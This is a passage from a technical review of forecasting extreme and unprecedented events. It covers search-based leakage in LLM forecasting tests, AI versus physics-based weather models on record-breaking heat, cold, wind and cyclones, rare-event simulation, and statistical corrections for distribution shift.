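A model trained only on old text can still learn the outcome if it searches the web during the test. In one example from Tan and colleagues, a model had to forecast in June 2025 which national leader would be the first to leave office. The search returned information from September, and the model's probability for the correct answer rose from 0% to 92%.

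Tan and colleagues measured how common this is by having 47 specialists in fields such as finance and meteorology audit 500 forecasting tasks. Without filtering, 43 of the tasks (8.6%) contained information from after the forecast date. The researchers then used two AI fact-checkers and kept an item only if both judged it genuine and agreed on when it became public. This reduced the number of affected tasks to 8 (1.6%). Five of the remaining leaks were only a day early, but one revealed US export licences for AI chips 24 days before officials issued them.

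A leakage rate of 1.6% is small for ordinary events but could be serious for rare ones. If shocks occur in 2% of tasks and all the leaks are in those tasks, the model could learn the answers to four fifths of them. Leaks are likely to be somewhat concentrated there, because journalists write more about a crisis that happened than about one that didn't.

The safest solution is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) records models' forecasts of US economic indicators before each release. But an event with a 2% daily chance would happen only about five times in a year of live daily forecasts, far too few to distinguish an accurate 2% forecast from a 1% forecast. Testing many unrelated questions at once helps, as long as most of the outcomes don't depend on the same crisis.

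Another solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date, then test them on crises after that date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions that had seen later text, by trading shares on each model's reading of the news. Later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another. A third model showed no gain. However, training a new model for every date is expensive, and the result applies only to that model, not to the commercial ones most people use.

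A model can fairly use what it remembers about the past, as long as it doesn't remember the outcome it is asked to forecast. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares what models remember about 1,300 settled prediction markets, where people bet on events, with their forecasts for 1,350 markets that are still open. It treats recall errors as a useful guide to where a model's forecasts will go wrong, though both kinds of error may come from gaps in the training data.

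### What a credible test needs

- Thresholds and a definition of the event that the researchers fix in advance, using only earlier data.
- Scores for every forecast, including those for days when nothing happened.
- A proper score for the whole distribution, a threshold-weighted score for the tail, and a separate check of calibration.
- A count of the separate extreme episodes in the test, not only of the extreme readings.
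- Data as they stood on the forecast date, news with verified publication dates, and a model whose training ended before the outcome.
- A simple rival forecast, such as the event's long-run frequency, under the same rules.

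## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

Weather is the clearest test of whether a model that learns from past data can forecast something the data don't contain. Data are plentiful, since most AI weather models train on about four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Researchers can check new forecasts against the weather every day. They can also compare AI models with a strong benchmark, the physics-based forecasts that weather services have used for decades. These forecasts come from solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, the equations treat record-breaking values no differently from any others. A neural network, however, has no training data beyond the historical record.

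On average, AI models now forecast better than physics-based ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI ensemble GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. But record-breaking weather contributes so little to such averages that a model could fail on all of it and still score better overall.

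### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on altered versions of weather data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

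Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on the full data and five on each of four reduced versions. The first version left out all times when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and about a quarter of the data. The second left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether having less data was itself harmful. The third left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and the fourth only in the North Atlantic. The team then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

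Forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 show the typical result. Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Networks trained on the full data forecast this strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no indication that the forecasts were wrong.

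The results were similar for the other storms. Even when a forecast began with a very strong cyclone, the networks trained without such storms weakened it towards the pressures in their training data. The networks trained on the smaller random dataset did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the amount of data wasn't the problem. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the failure, because all three groups forecast everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about equally well.

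The training data of the networks that failed still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These examples did not help the networks forecast tropical cyclones with similarly low pressures, because the two kinds of storm work differently. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs mainly from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Winds in the tropics also get much stronger as pressure falls, whereas low pressure farther north or south often comes with light winds.

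Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped networks forecast them in an ocean where they had seen none. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast that all the test storms there would intensify, with pressure in many falling well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better than those trained without any strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms in the training data, since the Western Pacific accounted for about half of the removed data.

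Messori and colleagues describe a later study that found the same kind of learning in a real event. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region, and two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to the models learning from similar events elsewhere in the training data, which they call translocation. Because a model trained on the whole world learns from rare events in many regions, an event that is unprecedented in one place may resemble several others in the data.

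The cyclone experiment was limited to one early model and one kind of extreme. It also left a large gap between the strongest tropical storms in training and those in the test, whereas many real events break records by small margins. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail too, because they learn in much the same way, but retraining those models would cost far more. They also found that even the successful networks didn't reproduce the balance between pressure and wind seen in real cyclones, so making networks obey this physical rule might not be enough to help them forecast stronger storms.

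### Physics-based models ahead on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested forecasts of real record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April 2026. For every land point on a global grid, excluding Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed for each calendar month over the period 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020, there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Of that year's temperature readings, taken twice a day at 244,450 points, about one in 1,100 was a heat record.

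The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four models give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Across all cases in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES. In the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

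The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. GraphCast struggled even though the version that made the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the period used to define the records.

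Zhang and colleagues added two more checks to address the forecaster's dilemma. One counted false alarms as well as missed records, and the other used only cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record. HRES did better on both. They expected AI ensembles, which learn from the same historical data, to have similar trouble, but they did not test any.

### AI ensembles ahead on record heat

Two groups tested AI ensembles in October 2026 and disputed the April study's conclusion. Their main objection is that the study compared an average of possible outcomes from each AI model with a single possible outcome from HRES. Wessel and colleagues found evidence for this objection in ECMWF's own forecasts. When a heat record was broken, HRES had forecast a higher temperature than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and its errors were much smaller. Both forecasts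 come from the same physics, so an ability to extrapolate can't explain the difference.

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensemble forecasts for 2022 from two AI systems, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The table shows the results for heat records, again defined by the highest values from 1979 to 2017.

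| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Actual records for each record forecast (ideal: 1) | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

During the European heatwave of July 2022, for example, London's temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts made 36 hours earlier and all 50 made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial chance to temperatures near the actual one.

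The corrected physics ensemble does just as well as the AI ensembles in the last column, so that column alone doesn't show an advantage for AI. The uncorrected physics ensemble misses many records because its forecasts are too close together and often too cool, which a simple correction can largely fix. But the correction goes too far, and the corrected ensemble forecasts many more records than occur. The AI ensembles are better because they miss few records and also forecast about the right number.

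Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They used the records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds and set others beyond them, measured in year-to-year standard deviations of each month's extreme. If a town's July record is 40°C and its July maximum has a year-to-year standard deviation of 1.5°C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43°C. The table shows how much lower the threshold-weighted CRPS was for the AI ensembles than for the physics ensemble, from the worst of the four to the best.

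| Type of record | At the old record, 2 days ahead | Two standard deviations beyond, 2 days ahead | At the old record, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 9–17% |

The wind results were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record, but the small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble were also about 5% worse, so only one of the four beat the physics ensemble throughout.

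Much of the AI models' gain in the heat results, which appears greatest for the most extreme events, comes from cases in which no record fell. Such cases account for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record two days ahead, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. When a heat record did fall, its CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and 18% worse for records broken by at least two standard deviations. For the other three AI ensembles, about 54–58% of the gain at the old record came from cases without a record, so they were also better when records fell.

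These comparisons on actual records are also biased, because they favour an ensemble that overstates the chance of extremes. The physics ensemble gave heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times the probability that its actual frequency justified. The evidence for AI is more direct for cold that far beyond the record, since all four AI ensembles had better tail scores than the physics ensemble when such cold occurred.

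### The choice of verification data

The two October studies disagree about the physics ensemble's main fault. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many very extreme ones. This may be partly because they checked the forecasts against different estimates of the actual temperature, which nobody measures at every point on a global grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts its forecasts.

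The two estimates often differ on whether a record was broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 in both. The choice of estimate also affects how the models rank. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the two AI ensembles had better Brier scores than the physics ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, but worse ones when scored against ERA5. In forecasts three and a half days ahead, which fall in the daytime over most land, they had better scores against both. An older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 had a clear lead when scored against ERA5 but the worst results against the operational analysis. AI models learn the peculiarities of their training data, and these can matter as much as forecasting skill when the models are scored on records.

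The choice of reference data also affects the April study, in which Zhang and colleagues mostly followed the usual practice of checking AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a similar test for 2020, using the same reference data for all models. With ERA5, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold two days ahead, but HRES had the smallest errors when they used the operational analysis instead. For actual wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset.

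Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. This is partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't capture every local peak.

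### How far the October results go

The main ensemble comparisons in both October studies cover only 2022, and a single heatwave can account for thousands of neighbouring cases. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations, and several of these may belong to the same event. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, which changes smoothly from place to place, so their results don't show whether AI can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record.

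Wessel and colleagues' record period ends in 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the "records" may therefore have been lower than values in the training data. The effect is probably modest. In a stable climate, a monthly maximum has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding those of the previous 39 years and a 1 in 44 chance of exceeding those of the previous 43, so about 9% of the monthly records for 2022 would already have been exceeded between 2018 and 2021. Warming probably increases that share. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided the problem by extending their record period to 2021, and still found that AI performed better on heat.

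More importantly, all these records are local. A temperature of 40°C breaks the record in London but is ordinary in Baghdad, so a model trained on the whole world has many examples of it. The October results therefore show that AI ensembles can forecast conditions that are new to a place, but not conditions that are new everywhere, where FourCastNet failed. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out such limits. The cyclone experiment and the October studies are compatible if AI models handle local records by drawing on similar weather from elsewhere, as the Dubai study suggests. None of the comparisons of records tested that explanation by retraining the models without the similar weather.

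### Missed records and false alarms

In October, Zhang, who led the April study, worked with Biegert and colleagues on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They compared HRES with three single-forecast AI models, including Aurora and GraphCast, on records broken in 2022, and judged all four against the operational analysis. The table shows what their published rates imply for every 100 records broken, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

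| Type of record | HRES: records forecast | HRES: false alarms | GraphCast: records forecast | GraphCast: false alarms | Aurora: records forecast | Aurora: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53 | 99 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 11 |
| Cold | 51 | 43 | 30 | 18 | 35 | 10 |
| Wind | 38 | 62 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 5 |

HRES caught more records of every type but raised many more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases where a record was broken, HRES was generally best, as in the April study. A score that also counted false alarms generally put Aurora first, and HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. After a statistical adjustment for each model's tendency to forecast too high or too low, no model was consistently best. Biegert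 and colleagues concluded that all the models contain similar amounts of information about records, although Pangu-Weather contains somewhat less, and that HRES has an advantage on records only when false alarms don't count.

The better model for someone acting on the forecasts depends on what each kind of error costs. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice only if a missed record costs more than about three times as much as a false alarm. It might suit a city that can open cooling centres cheaply better than a factory that has to stop production. Users could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast comes close to a record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms. A study that Messori and colleagues cite reached a similar conclusion about AIFS and HRES, finding HRES more valuable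 where protection is cheap relative to the losses it prevents.

The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues still ranks physics-based models ahead of AI models on record-breaking events. It covers 73 studies, only a handful of which deal with records, and it excludes preprints, so it omits the October results. Nearly all of its evidence concerns AI models that give single forecasts.

The case studies in the review show that AI models can often predict an unusual event but underestimate its severity. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and the temperature in one place fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they didn't capture how abrupt the change would be. During the record rainfall in the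 Chinese province of Henan in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more. AI models also tend to predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than their strength.

### Simulating the missing extremes

As Beucler, Neelin and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026), AI weather models still depend on physics-based models for training data and usually for the starting conditions of each forecast. Physics-based models can also simulate extremes that have never happened. Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare events more weight in training can't help if the data contain no such events, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated ones. Producing them takes a lot of computing, because an ordinary simulation has to cover thousands of simulated years to generate a few once-in-a-millennium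 heatwaves.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used AI forecasts to reduce the computing needed to simulate rare events. They started 400 runs of a physics-based climate model on 2 July and looked for extreme heat in France or the US Midwest in the week from 1 August. At set times, an AI model trained on 100 years of the climate model's output forecast how hot each run was likely to become. The method then copied the runs with the hottest forecasts and stopped others. To keep the probabilities correct, copies share the original run's weight, so if a run splits into four equal copies, each has a quarter of it.

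With 400 runs, this method accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, checked against 50,000 ordinary runs. The table compares the method with four alternatives.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 runs guided by AI forecasts | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate up to about once in 50 years |
| 400 runs guided by their current temperature | Falsely suggests an upper limit on heat beyond about once in 100 years |
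| Extreme value theory, fitted to 400 ordinary runs | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times wider |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even for events expected every few decades |

The AI model could identify which runs were heading for a heatwave, even though it couldn't estimate how often heatwaves occur. The physics-based model simulated the heatwaves, and the weights were used to estimate their probability. But Lancelin and colleagues used a simplified climate model with an unchanging climate, and they did not examine how well its rare heatwaves match real ones. The method reduces the computation needed to find out what a physics-based model implies about rare events, but it does not correct errors in that model.

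Generative AI can also produce new extremes directly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model trained on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. StormGen usually takes the first six hours of a real storm and generates many possible continuations. The usual alternative, storm transposition, moves real storms from the surrounding region to the place of interest.

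Tsao and colleagues measured what share of the most severe 2% of real storms had a close match in each collection of storms. The share was about 45% for StormGen's generated storms, 33% for an equally large collection of real storms and 3% for transposition. The difference between the first two was within the margin of error, so the generated storms were about as useful as real ones by this measure.

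In a harder test, Tsao and colleagues removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations from the beginning of each one. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak rainfall. This task was easier than the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve, because they specified that the storm should be extreme, though not how long or intense it should be. The test shows that StormGen can generate a plausible storm beyond its training data on request, but not that it would have predicted an extreme storm from the first hours of rain alone.

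The generated storms also tend to be too long and too wet. For two Houston watersheds, StormGen's median forecast of Harvey's 24-hour rainfall was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore recommend using the storms to test flood defences, but say their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. Even uncalibrated, the storms can show engineers variation in flooding that a single design figure leaves out. When Tsao and colleagues scaled different storms to the same 24-hour total for the two watersheds, peak flow varied more than twofold, depending on when and where the rain fell.

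## What can a model do when the distribution itself changes?

Record heatwaves follow the same physics as ordinary ones, but economies and road traffic have fewer fixed laws. A new tax or technology can change how people react to the same conditions, and a model that learned the old reactions may fail even where it has plenty of past data. The remedy depends on which part of the process has changed.

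### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs of a forecast and y for the outcome. Their joint probability splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the distribution of outcomes for given inputs. Each kind of shift changes a different factor.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) doesn't. Suppose a power company forecasts electricity demand from the temperature. A hot summer brings more 35°C days than the training data contain, but demand on such a day is the same as before.

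In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) doesn't. Suppose a bank forecasts which borrowers will default. In a recession the default rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the defaulters have the same mix of incomes and debts as earlier defaulters. The bank can then roughly double every borrower's odds of default, much as King and Zeng adjust the odds for samples that overrepresent wars. A 10% chance of default becomes about 18%.

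In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. If many households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, a freezing day brings more electricity demand than it used to.

### Reweighting the past

If only the inputs have changed, a modeller can make the old data resemble the new conditions by giving each training case the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Importance weighting gives past cases more weight if they will become more common and less if they will become rarer. If days above 35°C make up 5% of the training data but 20% of next summer, each of them gets a weight of 4 and every other day a weight of 0.84. The weighted average error on the old data is then a fair estimate of the average error next summer.

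The estimate gets less reliable as the future differs more from the training period. Suppose only one of 1,000 training days was above 38°C, but 10% of future days will be. That single day gets a weight of 100, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 92 equally weighted days. If no training day was above 42°C, there is no such day to weight, and the forecast for one depends entirely on how the model extrapolates.

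Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a version of reweighting for forecast ranges. They note that it works only if p(y | x) stays constant and the modeller knows the ratio w(x) or can estimate it very accurately. The modeller can't safely assume either condition just after a shock, when there are few new cases.

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

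Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do in new conditions. For any classifier h in a set of candidates H,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d + λ.

ε_old and ε_new are the error rates in the old and new conditions. The distance d measures how much the inputs have changed. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H could achieve.

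A classifier will do well in new conditions if it did well in the old ones, the inputs are similar, and some single rule works in both. For example, if the old error is 5%, half the distance is 10%, and λ is 4%, the new error is at most 19%.

The modeller can measure the old error from past data and estimate d as soon as new inputs arrive. But λ depends on outcomes in the new conditions, so before those outcomes exist the modeller can only assume that it is small. When forecasting far ahead, the modeller doesn't have the new inputs either, and so can't estimate d.

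A large upper limit doesn't prove that a classifier will fail, but some assumption about the future is unavoidable. The same past could be followed by a future in which the old relationship continues or one in which every "yes" becomes a "no". A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in the first future is wrong 95% of the time in the second, and the past data can't show which is coming. A method can therefore guarantee an error below 50% only by ruling out one of these futures.

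### When the average moves

Economic forecasters often assume that the long-run average of a series may jump while its movements around that average follow the old pattern. Hendry and his co-authors consider these jumps, called location shifts, the main cause of forecast failure. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, explains that most econometric models have a built-in equilibrium and forecast a return to it even after the actual equilibrium has moved. He cites the Bank of England's COMPASS model and a simple model of US output, which both forecast increases during the Great Recession while output was falling sharply.

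Suppose a monthly series follows

y = 5 + 0.5 × (last y) + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. The series settles at 10, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Then the constant falls from 5 to 2.5, and the series settles at 5. The old model still forecasts 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is 2.5 too high on average. Its mean squared error is 2.5² + 1 = 7.25. Repeating the last value gives a mean squared error of only 1.33, because that forecast has no old equilibrium to return to.

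Other changes can do much less harm. If the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9 but the average stays at 10, the old model's forecasts are still right on average, and the mean squared error rises only to 1.84.

Two standard remedies are intercept correction and differencing. Intercept correction adds the model's recent error to its next forecast, so if the last forecast was 2.5 too high, the forecaster lowers the next one by 2.5. Differencing means forecasting the change in the series instead of its level. In this example, the differenced model predicts that the next change will be half the last one, which gives the same forecasts as intercept correction with the full last error. The table shows the mean squared errors.

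| Forecast | Before the shift | First month of the shift | Second month | Once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Last value repeated | 1.33 | 7.58 | 2.90 | 1.33 |
| Old model plus its last error (or differenced) | 2 | 8.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 1.25 | 7.50 | 4.77 | 1.25 |

No method helps in the first month, because the forecaster makes that forecast before the shift. After that the corrections help a great deal, but they make forecasts less accurate in calm periods. Adding the last error doubles the mean squared error in those periods because it adds last month's noise to the forecast. Averaging the last four errors adds less noise but takes four months to correct the forecast fully.

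Still, repeating the last value every month has a lower total error if forecasters would otherwise use the old model for a year after each shift, and if shifts come at least once every 16 years or so.

*Position* (2026), an essay critical of universal forecasting models, proposes judging models mainly by their time to recovery, the number of observations until the error returns to its pre-break level. Adding the last error ranks best in the table by that measure because it recovers after one month. But the measure does not account for how large the error was to begin with, and this method has the largest error of the four in calm periods.

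Intercept correction can also make the forecast worse if the error had another cause. In a preliminary paper, *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, Hendry (2005) points out that a measurement error needs a correction of the opposite sign to the one for a location shift. If a typing mistake makes the latest value 2.5 too low, the old model's next forecast is 1.25 too low, and adding the last error makes it 3.75 too low.

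### Corrections in practice

Hendry's example is a model of the British money supply. A change in the law in 1984 let banks pay interest on chequing accounts, which made holding money in them much cheaper. The model measured the cost of holding money by market interest rates alone, and it predicted a large fall in inflation-adjusted money holdings during their largest rise on record. Almost none of the 20 quarterly outcomes from mid-1984 to mid-1989 were within its forecast ranges. Differencing the model removed the systematic error but widened the ranges.

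Hendry also tested a model that allowed for the interest on chequing accounts. Its errors averaged 0.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.19%. A much cruder method, which assumes that growth next quarter will equal growth this quarter, had an average error of almost zero but a standard deviation of 2.25%, so the model that included the cause of the shift was more accurate overall. However, that model used current values of other variables, and the shift now appeared in the interest rate it relied on, which was hard to forecast. The model was better at forecasting the effects of the change in the law, but not at forecasting the change itself.

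More recent evidence also suggests that corrections help mainly after shifts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adds part of the last error to the average of several forecasts. Over the full period excluding the pandemic, the improvement was small, and the best correction used only about 30% of the error. From 2022 to mid-2025, the corrected forecasts were 12% better than the uncorrected average. To limit the harm from corrections in calm periods, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) combines the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, giving more weight to whichever has done better.

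Forecasters can also use an earlier episode to correct a forecast, instead of waiting for the model to fail. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, adds to its forecasts the errors a simple model would have made during the 1970s inflation. *postshock* (2026), a software package, combines the estimated effects of several similar shocks. Such corrections could improve even the first forecast after a shock, but someone has to recognize the shock and choose the right comparison. *Who Saw It Coming?* acknowledges that its choice of a single 12-month period from 1978–79 is somewhat arbitrary, and also tests an average over many starting dates.

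### Widening the forecast range after misses

Conformal prediction sets the width of a forecast range from past errors, so after a shift the range may be much too narrow. Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference to correct this. The forecaster chooses a target miss rate α, such as 10%, but sets each range using a working rate αₜ, which changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

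Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome was outside the range and 0 if it was inside, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, while a hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

Whatever the data, after T forecasts the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

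The proof relies on the working rate staying close to the interval from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't be a miss and the rate rises again. But the guarantee takes many forecasts to become useful. If the working rate starts at 10% and γ is 0.005, the share of misses can still be 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 forecasts, and 3.6 points after 5,000.

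Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share price volatility, using a standard model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal ranges missed far too often, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage. The adaptive method also did well on the 11 other shares in the test. However, Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 days, so 20 extra misses at the start of the crisis would have lowered the average by only 4 percentage points.

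The method restores coverage but does not make the forecast more accurate. In the earlier example, the old model's 90% range is its forecast plus or minus 1.64, and after the shift about 80% of outcomes fall outside it. If the forecast is not corrected, the range must widen to about ±3.8 to bring the share of outcomes outside it back to 10%. That is more than twice the width that a model with the right average would need. With γ = 0.005 and calibration errors from before the shift, the range takes about three years of monthly data to widen this much.

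A larger step lets the range adapt faster but makes it less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row can push the working rate from 10% to below zero, which makes the range infinitely wide. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to shifts without needing their size in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors that determine the width. All of these methods respond to misses, so they can't predict a shift.

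### Foundation models after a shift

Researchers have also tested how trained models perform when the data changes and nobody corrects them. *Wild-Time* (2022), an early benchmark, collected seven datasets from different fields that had changed naturally over time. Newer tests cover time-series foundation models, large models trained on many numerical series and applied to new ones without retraining.

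These models have some built-in protection against location shifts. Many of them rescale the recent values they receive, called the input window, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, make a forecast, and convert it back. If f is the forecast and x the window, then for any positive a and any b,

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.

If every value in the window rises by 50, the forecast rises by 50 too. A location shift therefore does no harm once the window contains only values from after the shift.

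A jump in a series' level harms forecasts most while the model's input window contains values from both before and after the jump. *SynForecast* (2026) tested three older methods on 300 artificial monthly series, with and without a jump of three standard deviations. A neural network with an 18-month window was strongly affected by jumps within those months and almost unaffected by earlier ones. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, lost little accuracy if the jump was at least six months old.

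Rescaling doesn't help if the shape of the pattern changes. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM on nine shifts in traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the errors stayed the same or fell. But on weekends in San Diego, Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%, and a plain historical average beat both. This shift was the mildest of the three in San Diego by standard measures of distance between distributions, because those measures mostly reflect changes in level, which the models remove.

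Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays, probably because its window covered 128 hours, just over five days, and so included no earlier Saturday. Bishi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a smaller traffic model on equal amounts of data with and without weekends. Its average weekend error was 15 vehicles per quarter-hour when the training data included weekends and 29 when it didn't.

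They also tried adjusting Chronos-2 to each new window, after tuning the method on weekdays. Its weekday forecasts improved, but its weekend error rose from 26.1 to 27.8. A rule that switched to the historical average at weekends reduced the error to 21.6. The rule works only because the date of the shift is known in advance from the calendar.

### Foundation models in economic crises

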